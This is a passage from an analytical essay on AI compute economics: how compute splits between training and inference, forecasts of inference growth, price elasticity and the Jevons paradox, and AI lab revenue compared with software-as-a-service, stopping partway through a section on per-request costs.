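Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI, gives a theoretical reason to expect that neither training nor inference will dominate. Erdil developed the argument after noticing that the two used similar amounts of compute. OpenAI was then generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, and developers trained leading models on roughly 10 trillion. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, because the chips must also work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight. Training a leading model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to OpenAI's yearly output.

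Erdil says a developer can substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. It can train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, so that every later answer takes less compute. Epoch AI also lists distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A developer can instead use less compute for training and more for inference, by having the model reason at length or produce many answers and pick the best.

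Suppose that a tenfold rise in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute with no change in quality. Then the product of the two is fixed. Suppose this product is 100, with both measured in the same unit. A lab that uses 1 unit for training needs 100 for inference, a total of 101. If it uses 10 for training, it needs only 10 for inference, and the total falls to 20. This is the lowest possible total, because the sum of two positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal.

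If a tenfold rise in training compute instead replaces a hundredfold rise in inference compute, the fixed quantity becomes T² × I. In the table, this quantity is 1,000 so that both cases include the point where T and I are both 10.

| Training | Inference at 10 for 10 | Total | Inference at 10 for 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
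| 12.6 | 7.9 | 20.5 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

Training is now the more efficient use of compute, and the most efficient plan gives it two-thirds of the total. But that plan saves only 6% over an even split, so a lab loses little if it misjudges how much training compute can substitute for inference compute.

Suppose that β orders of magnitude of training compute (T) can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute (I). Quality then stays constant as long as T^α × I^β does. For a given quality, total compute is lowest when a small shift between training and inference no longer reduces it, which requires αI = βT. Training therefore gets α/(α + β) of the total and inference gets β/(α + β). For the best split to give training ten times as much compute as inference, a tenfold increase in training would have to replace a ten-billionfold increase in inference. For it to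 give inference ten times as much as training, a tenfold increase in training would have to reduce inference compute by only about a fifth.

Measured exchange rates between training and inference compute are far from either extreme. Villalobos (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, found that generating many answers and filtering them could reduce training compute by one order of magnitude if inference compute rose by about 1.5. Erdil's formula implies that training should then get 60% of compute. When answers are easy to check, as when a computer can test a piece of code, six more orders of magnitude of inference could replace three of training, which implies 67%. Changing the size of the model and its training data could save 1.2 orders of magnitude of training for 0.7 more of inference, which implies 37%.

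OpenAI's 2024 accounts loosely fit the argument. Inference cost 3.6 times as much as the final training runs, while total R&D, which includes experiments, cost 2.8 times as much as inference. Experiments belong at least partly on the training side, because labs use them to find cheaper ways to reach a given quality. Whatever share of them is counted as training, training and inference costs stay within a factor of four of each other, as Erdil expected. This is weak confirmation, because a factor of four either way allows inference to be anywhere from 20% to 80% of the total.

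By the same logic, if customers ask for a hundred times as many answers of the same quality, developers can minimize total compute by using ten times as much for training, so that each answer takes a tenth as much to produce. Total inference compute then rises tenfold rather than a hundredfold. A forecast that multiplies today's compute per answer by a future number of answers leaves out this adjustment. But Villalobos found that, even with techniques combined, the trade-off spans only two or three orders of magnitude, after which extra training would no longer reduce the compute per answer and inference could come to use most of the compute. Developers also have to choose how much to train before they know how many customers they will have, and they may prefer to use any savings to improve their answers.

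### Running models to improve models

Erdil's two quantities, training compute and inference compute, are easy to distinguish in theory but overlap inside a lab, because developers increasingly train models on the output of other models or of earlier versions of the same model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is technically inference, though it happens during training. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 77%. Its share of chip time would probably be higher than its share of operations, because decoding uses the chips' arithmetic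 units inefficiently. Synthetic data also involves both inference and training, since one model generates the text and another trains on it.

Research agents are a third internal use of compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. AI-driven work took about 12% of the company's AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, a small use of compute would become a large one within a year, though no company could sustain the rate for long.

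In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) define categories of compute use precisely because they want auditors to be able to check whether a lab has slowed its research. They class evaluations, internal coding agents and the attempts generated in reinforcement learning as "internal inference", separate from serving customers. They also distinguish customer traffic that the lab later uses for training, since the same conversation can both earn revenue and become training data.

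Inference's forecast share of compute can depend heavily on how inference is defined. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that in 2027 the leading lab will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data, 5–10% for running AI researchers, and about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. Under the accounting that OpenAI and Anthropic use, only the customers' share counts as inference, which makes it about a fifth of the total. If inference includes all running of finished models, it is close to half, even before adding any reinforcement learning in the training runs. The wider definition is a better guide to which chips the lab needs, because generating synthetic data strains memory in much the same way as answering customers does, but only the compute used for customers brings in revenue.

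Recent evidence suggests that final training runs are small. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying the same and adding that many models were well below that level. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

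A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100 that sustains a fifth of its peak 8-bit rate, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. More than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, enough to pay for at least 30 such runs, but Anthropic released far fewer models than that. Some models must have cost more, because "most" implies exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same LessWrong post, pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be among them. Even so, most of the R&D money must have gone to experiments, data generation and other research.

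A total of 10²⁶ operations is also modest compared with inference. Kimi K2.6 would use that many to process 1.6 quadrillion tokens, about half the number Google processed in a month in the spring of 2026. A forecaster who estimates total demand from the size of published training runs, and assumes inference uses an equal amount, will therefore get a figure that is far too low.

### The case for a lasting shift, and the labs' reasons to resist it

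Those who expect inference to account for most compute point out that a lab pays to train a model only once, however much the model is used. If a $140 million training run produces a model that answers ten billion requests, training adds 1.4 cents to the cost of each. At a hundred billion requests, it adds 0.14 cents. The cost of computing each answer doesn't fall in this way as requests increase, so inference should take a rising share of the lab's spending as use grows, unless the lab keeps raising its training budget.

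Reasoning models strengthen the point because they use more compute on each answer to get it right. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that labs may be moving from scaling up pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, to scaling up inference. It raises the possibility that pretraining has stopped growing at about the size of GPT-4. Kaplan's figures count against a general stall. Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text, has kept falling, including in an internal model from November 2026. But a falling loss doesn't prove that training runs are growing quickly, since better data and algorithms can lower it too, and most of the year's Claude models used comparatively little compute.

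Epoch AI accepts that inference costs recur with every use but doubts that they stay high for any given task, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls rapidly. A task that needs a long, expensive chain of reasoning this year may need only a short one from next year's model. Inference's share of compute will keep growing only if users move on to harder tasks, or request many more easy ones, faster than answers become cheaper. The growth in tokens suggests that this has happened so far.

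Labs have strong reasons to limit the share of their compute that goes to inference. A model that leads the market today will probably look weak within a year, and customers will leave a lab that has nothing better to offer. A lab that only runs old models on rented chips is close to a cloud business, with thin profits because competitors can supply the same thing. Investors who are funding a lab in the hope of much more capable systems would take a collapse in research spending as a sign that it no longer expects to build them. On this view, revenue from customers is a way to finance the next model.

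When chips are short, as they were in 2026, a lab gives up sales for every chip it uses for research. Anthropic still spent more on R&D compute in six months than in all of 2025, which it could do partly because its margins rose. OpenAI shifted compute towards inference in 2025, bringing its split closer to even. With one large lab moving in each direction, there is no trend to extrapolate. A range of 30% to 60% for the labs' inference share over the next few years fits the evidence better than a forecast that inference will take nearly all compute.

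Shifting compute from training to inference can add only so much growth over a decade, because inference's share can't exceed 100%. A lab that raised that share from a third to 90% over ten years would multiply its inference capacity by 2.7, which adds about 10% a year to growth. Taking a larger share of the world's chips could add more. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of global compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, four times where it began. Together, the two changes would let their inference capacity grow about 11 times as much as the world's compute. Beyond that, it could grow only as fast as the industry installs new chips or finds ways to get more out of them.

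## What would a thousandfold rise in ten years require?

For inference compute to rise a thousandfold in ten years, it would have to roughly double every year. The computing power of the world's AI chips has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI puts its growth at 3.4-fold a year, which would compound to about 200,000-fold over a decade. The ten-year total is very sensitive to the yearly rate, since growth of 1.5-fold a year gives a 58-fold rise and 2.5-fold a year gives a 9,500-fold rise.

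### Forecasts on a scale of yearly growth

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the largest claim, though it concerns past growth. According to Nvidia's account of his March 2026 speech at the company's GTC conference, he said that "computing demand has increased by 1 million times over the last few years". He multiplied a 10,000-fold rise in inference, which he attributed to agents that think at length, by a hundredfold rise in demand from end users since 2023 (jazracherif, *GTC 2026 Keynote*, 2026).

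Huang's figure works out to a hundredfold increase each year for three years. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the world's AI computing power grew about 39-fold over the same period. Even if the share used for inference had risen tenfold, the chips could have run only about 400 times as much inference. His figure makes more sense as a comparison between a short chatbot answer in 2023 and a long agent task in 2026, and only a fraction of requests have changed that much. In the same speech, he forecast at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia had $111 billion of compute revenue in nine months of 2025, so meeting that forecast would require sales to roughly double each year.

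Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, told employees in November 2025 that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity*). Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, which would produce a thousandfold increase in five years. Reaching that in four years would take 5.6-fold growth a year.

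Serving capacity is a different quantity from operations or dollars. According to The Decoder, Vahdat's slide outlined a thousandfold gain without much more energy or money, and TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months* says the gain must come at the same cost and power consumption. If Google met the target on those terms, its spending on serving would hardly rise, and nearly all of the gain would have to come from better chips and more efficient models and software. A Google spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company was also making new investments, so the real plan probably allows for more spending. Traffic on Google's APIs has since grown about 4.6-fold a year, close to the target rate, though more tokens don't always require proportionally more capacity.

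S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) forecasts spending in dollars instead, based on interviewing 163 vendors and modeling their revenue. It forecasts that spending on AI infrastructure will rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, or 28% a year. Within that total, spending on inference would rise from $101 billion to $532 billion, or 39% a year.

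Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, according to Matsuoka, who treats this as an upper limit because the bank published it in early May 2026, when companies were only beginning to ration their use. *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand* forecasts that computing operations, for training and inference combined, will grow by 79% a year through 2030.

| Forecast or trend | Unit | Growth a year | Ten years at that rate |
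|---|---|---|---|
| All AI infrastructure, 2025–2030 (S&P Global) | Dollars | 1.28-fold | 12-fold |
| Inference infrastructure, 2025–2030 (S&P Global) | Dollars | 1.39-fold | 27-fold |
| Computing demand to 2030 (itsericding) | Operations | 1.79-fold | 340-fold |
| A thousandfold rise in ten years | Any | 2.0-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026–2030 (Matsuoka) | Tokens | 2.2-fold | 2,800-fold |
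| Recent growth of world capacity (Epoch AI) | Operations | 3.4-fold | 200,000-fold |
| Google's aim (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Serving capacity | 4.0-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Much of the spread between forecasts arises because some measure dollars and others measure operations. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, S&P Global's 39% annual growth in inference spending becomes 95% annual growth in operations, or nearly 800-fold growth in ten years. A dollar forecast that looks ordinary can therefore imply close to a thousandfold rise in operations.

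None of these forecasters says the rate will hold for ten years, and several expect it to fall. Itsericding's forecast averages 79% growth a year, but growth drops from 2.8-fold in 2026 to 1.2-fold in 2030. If it stayed at 1.2-fold after 2030, the total rise from 2025 to 2035 would be 33-fold, a tenth of what the average rate gives. In a forecast for the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on the one from AI 2027, growth in global AI compute slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on chip production. The 200,000-fold and million-fold figures in the table are best treated as proof that current rates can't last.

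### Users, tasks, tokens and operations

Demand for inference compute is the product of four quantities:

users × tasks per user × tokens per task × computation per token

*A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026), which examines whether mobile networks could sell inference on their spare chips, supplies starting values for the middle two. It assumes that each user makes 14.4 requests a day, at 969 tokens each. A billion people having short chats like these would generate about 160 million tokens a second, which is only 1–3% of actual world use, estimated at either 5 billion or 11.4 billion tokens a second. Agents, search summaries and companies' own software must generate most of the rest. If a billion people do make 14.4 requests a day, total use averages 30,000 to 70,000 tokens per request, including everything that software does on the user's behalf.

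The number of **users** has the least room to grow. More than a billion people already use AI, and Google's Gemini app alone passed that number in 2026. The world has about 8 billion people, so the number of users can't grow much more than eightfold. Existing users can still use AI more often. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) put daily users at only 200 to 300 million that year.

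**Tasks per user** have no such ceiling, because software can start tasks without being asked. But extrapolating them can easily produce absurd results. The mobile-network model has requests per user growing 16-fold a year. Within three years, each user would be making a request every second and a half, day and night. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) describes a scenario in which 1.47 billion people each have phone apps making 60 AI requests a second at peak times. At 969 tokens per request, that would be at least 7,000 times the world's current token volume. Apps that used AI so often would more likely send tiny requests to a small model on the phone, which would need no data centre.

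**Tokens per task** have grown quickly as customers moved from chat to agents, which use about 15 times as many tokens per request. a16z found that reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen steadily since early 2025, as developers shifted towards requests with several steps and outside tools. Longer inputs also increase tokens per task, but agents spend many of those input tokens rereading their own earlier work, so customers can cut more waste here than in the other factors.

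**Computation per token** could rise or fall. At Nvidia's 2025 conference, Huang said that reasoning models need 20 times as many tokens and 150 times as much computation per query as earlier models, according to Foundation Capital's *NVIDIA's "AI Factory" Bet*. These figures imply 7.5 times as much computation per token, which larger models and longer contexts could explain. But the average has probably been falling, since token counts have grown faster than computing capacity.

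Video and images would push it back up. Itsericding expects them to overtake text around the end of 2026 and to need eleven times as many operations in 2027 as in 2025. However, over three-quarters of that video work would be rendering generated 3D worlds, which gaming chips in homes and offices already do.

Robots and always-running agents could raise both the number of tasks and the number of tokens. At a trade fair in June 2026, Huang presented one pattern of computing, built around agents, for the cloud, the PC, the car and the humanoid robot (James 2026, *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'*). *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* describes a possible future with billions or even trillions of agents. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second without pause, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's capacity estimates, produces 3 million a day. If the world's tokens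 divide between input and output as in the contract example, chips now generate 0.6 to 1.3 billion output tokens a second. A billion such agents would generate 35 billion a second, roughly 30 to 60 times as many. A thousandfold rise would take 16 to 36 billion agents, or two to four for every person alive.

### A low, a middle and a high case

The multipliers below are illustrations chosen to fit this evidence, and each covers ten years.

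| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tasks per user | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| Tokens per task | 5 | 25 | 200 |
| Computation per token | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Inference compute** | **10** | **1,000** | **180,000** |
| Growth a year | 1.26-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.35-fold |
| Tokens per user per day | 6–15 million | 110–250 million | 4–10 billion |

Tokens per task contribute most to the spread. If the other three factors keep their middle values, moving tokens per task from its low value to its high one changes the result from 200-fold to 8,000-fold. Doing the same with tasks per user changes it from 300-fold to 5,000-fold, and with computation per token from about 330-fold to 3,000-fold. The number of users matters least, changing the result only from 500-fold to 1,500-fold.

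Heavy use at Meta came to about 23 million tokens per employee per day, including input. In the low case, two billion people each use a quarter to two-thirds of that amount. In the middle case, four billion people each use five to ten times that amount. People would not read or even request most of those tokens. Agents would have to do for ordinary users the long stretches of work that only a few technology companies now pay for. In the high case, six billion people each use 200 to 400 times the Meta amount, which is hard to imagine without machines that run constantly and mostly serve other machines.

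The middle case also assumes that computation per token stays flat. If it fell by 30% a year for ten years, the rate Matsuoka estimates for data movement, the middle case would shrink from 1,000-fold to 28-fold. Matsuoka also thinks the gains may slow, because engineers have compressed caches almost as far as information theory allows. If the decline were 15% a year, the rise would be about 200-fold. Both figures assume the same number of tokens as the middle case, though customers will probably use more AI if it gets cheaper.

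### What efficiency does to computing

Suppose engineers raise serving efficiency by a factor of e, so an answer of the same quality takes 1/e as much computing, and sellers cut the price by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy e^ε times as many answers. Total computing and total spending therefore both change by a factor of e^ε ÷ e, which is e^(ε − 1).

Here is the result when efficiency rises sixfold:

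| Elasticity | Answers bought | Computing and spending | After ten such gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.2 times as many | 30% less | 1/36 of the original |
| 1.0 | 6 times as many | No change | No change |
| 1.2 | 8.6 times as many | 43% more | 36 times the original |

With an elasticity of exactly one, efficiency has no effect on the computing required. At any other elasticity, the effect compounds over time. If efficiency rose sixfold every year for a decade, the computing required at the end would be about 1,300 times greater with an elasticity of 1.2 than with one of 0.8.

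The formula holds only if sellers pass on the whole saving. If they kept prices unchanged and took the saving as profit, customers would buy no more than before, and computing would fall to a sixth of its previous level. Sellers who are short of chips have little reason to pass on the full saving, so efficiency gains may reduce the computing used per answer without attracting much new demand until capacity catches up.

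Cheaper chips lower the cost of each operation but, unlike better software, don't reduce the number of operations an answer takes, so computing rises by the full increase in answers. With an elasticity of one, if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, customers could spend the same amount every year and buy 29 times as much computing after ten years.

Serving efficiency alone could produce a thousandfold rise only if demand were very elastic. The elasticity would have to be 1.39 if efficiency rose sixfold every year, or 2.35 if prices at constant quality fell by 40% a year, as in Zhu's index. Otherwise, most of the increase must come from people wanting more AI at any given price, because it can do new things or they have learned to use it.

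### Do cheaper tokens raise spending?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine made its use more efficient. This effect, known as the Jevons paradox, requires an elasticity above one. Foundation Capital recounts that Huang made the same argument about AI after Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats the surge in AI use after that release as an example of the paradox.

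*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the most quoted figures, which come from the consulting firm Bain. The cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%, which implies that spending rose 2.75-fold. If the lower price had caused all of the growth in tokens, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But Bain points to other causes. Companies upgraded to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and they gave agents harder tasks that took more tokens. Many would have done so even if prices had stayed the same, so the true elasticity must be lower.

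The size of the price fall is also in dispute. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid during 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept moving to better models. The price of the best model available has often risen. According to *There's not enough AI* (tomtunguz), Google's flagship went from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50, twice the price of Opus 5. A falling price per token therefore can't explain OpenRouter's growth in 2025, though a falling price per unit of quality or the improvement in quality itself might.

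Even the spending data are ambiguous. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, citing an index from the data company Silicon Data. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses what appears to be the same index as a measure of the average price per token, weighted by use. If this reading is right, the doubling means that customers paid more per token as they chose more expensive models, and it is not direct evidence of a change in total spending.

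#### The best direct estimate

Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price by studying open models. Any company with enough chips can serve an open model, so customers can buy the same one from several providers at different prices. The researchers compared each provider's daily token sales with its price over 32,539 observations, adjusting for speed, delay and the length of input the provider accepted.

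A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55 (ignoring the minus sign). That estimate is misleading because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing only providers of the same model raised it to 1.08. Also removing lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, also describes the elasticity on OpenRouter as almost exactly one, and reports that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's token volume.

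The elasticity for the whole market must be lower than 1.11. A provider that cuts its price by 10% gains customers from rivals that serve the same model, but if all providers cut their prices by 10%, the only new customers are people who weren't using AI for the task. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap providers automatically, which makes buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run.

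They are right to leave the long run open, because daily price changes can't show how many companies will redesign their work around AI after several years of low prices. Their case studies of new models are also mixed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users almost one for one from its predecessor, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring new demand without displacing much existing use.

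#### A price fall in the summer of 2026

Token prices, weighted by use, fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August. AI spending per employee still rose from June to July, by 9% at the median firm, 25% for the top tenth of firms and 49% for the top 1%, according to data from more than 70,000 firms that use the payments company Ramp. Flight reads this as tentative evidence that demand is elastic.

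A rough calculation supports that reading only for the heaviest users. If the whole price fall had reached customers in July, the median firm would have bought 1.8 times as many tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. But token use was already growing between 4.6-fold and tenfold a year, so it would have risen by 14–21% in a month anyway. Excluding that growth, the median firm's elasticity drops to between 0.8 and 0.9, but the top 1% still have an elasticity of 1.4 to 1.5.

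These numbers are uncertain. Part of the price fall came after July, and the Ramp data include subscriptions and rented chips as well as tokens. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller changes its prices. Still, a gap between heavy and typical users is plausible, because firms that already run agents can quickly find more work for them.

Budgets will also hold the elasticity down. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee, according to Rogelberg. An employee who always spends up to a fixed cap has an elasticity of one, since halving the price doubles the tokens they buy. If many companies manage AI this way, more efficient serving will not change their demand for computing.

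Critics of the Jevons argument doubt that demand can keep pace with efficiency gains for long. Foundation Capital notes that the value of further AI use may level off in some jobs, and that good enough models may run without large clusters of expensive chips. Matsuoka points out that efficiency gains are permanent, while customers can stop increasing their use at any time. He gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which token use keeps growing at least 2.5-fold a year to 2030. Even at 2.5-fold growth, with the data moved per token falling 30% a year, memory traffic would grow only 1.75-fold annually, or about 270-fold over a decade.

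An elasticity near one is the most defensible assumption for the market as a whole. Efficiency gains then have little net effect on how much computing is used, and its growth depends on how much more customers are willing to spend and how much computing each dollar buys.

### The bill for a thousandfold rise

If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, it buys 29 times as much after ten years. A thousandfold rise in computing would then cost about 35 times today's annual spending. S&P Global put spending on inference infrastructure at $101 billion in 2025, so the annual bill would reach $3.5 trillion.

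Customers would have to pay more than that, because AI companies also need revenue to cover research, staff and profit. In Dylan Patel's example, Anthropic spends $40 billion on compute for every $60 billion of revenue. At that ratio, customers would pay $5.2 trillion a year. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and a little over half of that, perhaps $60 trillion, is pay for work. Inference would cost 4% of current world output, or 9% of current pay for work. If the economy grows by 5% a year in dollars, those shares would fall to 2.7% and 5.4% in ten years.

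The assumption of 1.4 is somewhat optimistic. In Matsuoka's model, the hardware cost of an operation falls by 25% a year, so a dollar buys 1.33 times as much computing each year. This is close to the long-run trend that Epoch AI found. During a memory shortage, the cost falls by only 10% a year.

| Computing per dollar, growth a year | Gain in ten years | Spending needed for a thousandfold rise | Share of current world output |
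|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 29-fold | $3.5 trillion (35 times) | 3% |
| 1.33-fold (Matsuoka) | 18-fold | $5.7 trillion (56 times) | 5% |
| 1.11-fold for four years, then 1.33-fold | 8.6-fold | $11.8 trillion (117 times) | 10% |
| 1.11-fold throughout | 2.9-fold | $35 trillion (350 times) | 29% |

A four-year memory shortage would thus more than triple the bill compared with the optimistic case. Slower growth would lower the bill, because chips last for several years. Chips less than a year old provide about 70% of the computing power in use when the total grows 3.4-fold a year, but only half when it doubles each year. Buying a smaller share of the total each year would reduce the multiple in the top row from 35 to about 25.

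Training could add much more spending. If developers keep training and inference in rough balance, the whole AI infrastructure budget of $337 billion would have to grow about as fast as inference spending. Thirty-five times that budget is $11.7 trillion, a tenth of current world output.

Uber's cap comes to $18,000 a year per worker. About 290 million workers, roughly 8% of the world's workforce, would have to spend that much to reach the $5.2 trillion. Spread over all workers, the total is about $120 each a month. At the median firm in Ramp's data, monthly spending per employee had risen by only $9.63 since October 2023, compared with $6,542 among the top 1%. A thousandfold rise therefore depends on high spending spreading well beyond the firms that now account for most of the growth.

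Some businesses expect to spend far more. Bain imagines a company that spends 30% of its operating expenses on tokens and 70% on staff. If every employer spent in that ratio and total pay stayed at today's level, they would spend about $26 trillion a year on tokens, enough for a roughly 5,000-fold rise at the optimistic hardware rate. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, has said that computing already costs his team far more than its employees do. His team does AI research, so its spending is weak evidence of what a hospital or a hotel would pay.

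Cost is a stronger reason to rule out the high case. A 180,000-fold rise would cost about $630 trillion a year, five times current world output. To keep spending on inference below a tenth of the world economy in ten years, the computing that a dollar buys would have to nearly double every year, far faster than any trend in chip prices. A thousandfold rise would not require computing per dollar to improve faster than it has in the past, but spending on inference would have to grow by 43% a year for ten years. S&P Global expects it to grow by 39% a year over the five years to 2030.

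## How does AI revenue compare with software revenue?

Spending on inference can grow by 43% a year for a decade only if customers pay for it. Business software is the natural comparison because the same companies buy it, often through the same cloud platforms. In November 2024, the research firm Gartner forecast that customers would spend $299 billion on software as a service (SaaS), or software rented by subscription over the internet, in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. At the same growth rate, they would spend about $355 billion in 2026.

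In 2025 the two largest AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, together earned about 6% as much as the SaaS industry. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, according to the leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic had $4.6 billion. By late 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Together that is $131 billion, more than a third of the estimated SaaS total. Anthropic added $72 billion of annualized revenue in ten months, while Gartner had expected the SaaS industry to add $48 billion in 2025.

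The two markets overlap, so adding their revenues together would count some money twice. A ChatGPT subscription is itself a software subscription. When a software company builds Claude into its product, it pays Anthropic part of its subscription revenue, and that money appears in both totals.

Growth at the labs has also become uneven. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then barely moved in October and November and ended about 20% below the company's internal target, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, cites the company's prospectus as showing that quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If sustained for a year, 47% quarterly growth would still increase revenue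 more than 4.6-fold.

OpenAI's plateau looks more like a loss of market share than a halt in demand. Forlini reports that customers received its newest model poorly and that Google was gaining share. Anthropic kept growing through October, but it warned in the same filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

### What an annualized figure contains

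Annualized revenue, or run-rate revenue, is revenue from a short period scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $6.75 billion in October can multiply by twelve and report annualized revenue of $81 billion. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, this figure is far higher than its revenue in any past year. Anthropic's actual revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion.

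Software companies quote annualized figures too, but many of their customers have signed contracts for a year or more, so much of that revenue is already committed. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, shows that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 depended on usage. Many of the customers behind that revenue can cut back with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about two months' worth at October's rate. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so a busy month can raise its figure too.

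Sales through partners create another difference. When a company buys $100 of Claude use through Amazon's cloud platform, Anthropic uses gross counting: it books the full $100 as revenue and records Amazon's fee, about $16, as a marketing cost. Under net counting, it would subtract the fee first and book about $84, but its profit would be the same.

In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, and Anthropic paid them $351 million in fees. These figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report that relays Reuters' reading of the prospectus. Anthropic reports this revenue gross, before subtracting the fees, and OpenAI has told investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require gross reporting because it is the main party to the sale. The fees were 8% of Anthropic's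 revenue in 2025. At the same rate, they would be about $6 billion on annualized revenue of $81 billion, so OpenAI's claim is plausible for the annualized figures of 2026.

The method matters more for OpenAI, which used to book only a fifth of what Microsoft earned by reselling its models. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the correction a month later. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) traced the $20 billion gap to partner sales, which the higher figure had included in full. Anthropic's revenue is therefore about 60% higher than OpenAI's if each company uses its own method, but only about 16% higher if both count partner sales in full.

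### The cost of one more request

Once a software company has written a program, serving another user costs it almost nothing, but an AI company has to buy compute for every request. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the contract summary from the first section, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, costs the customer 5.2 cents.

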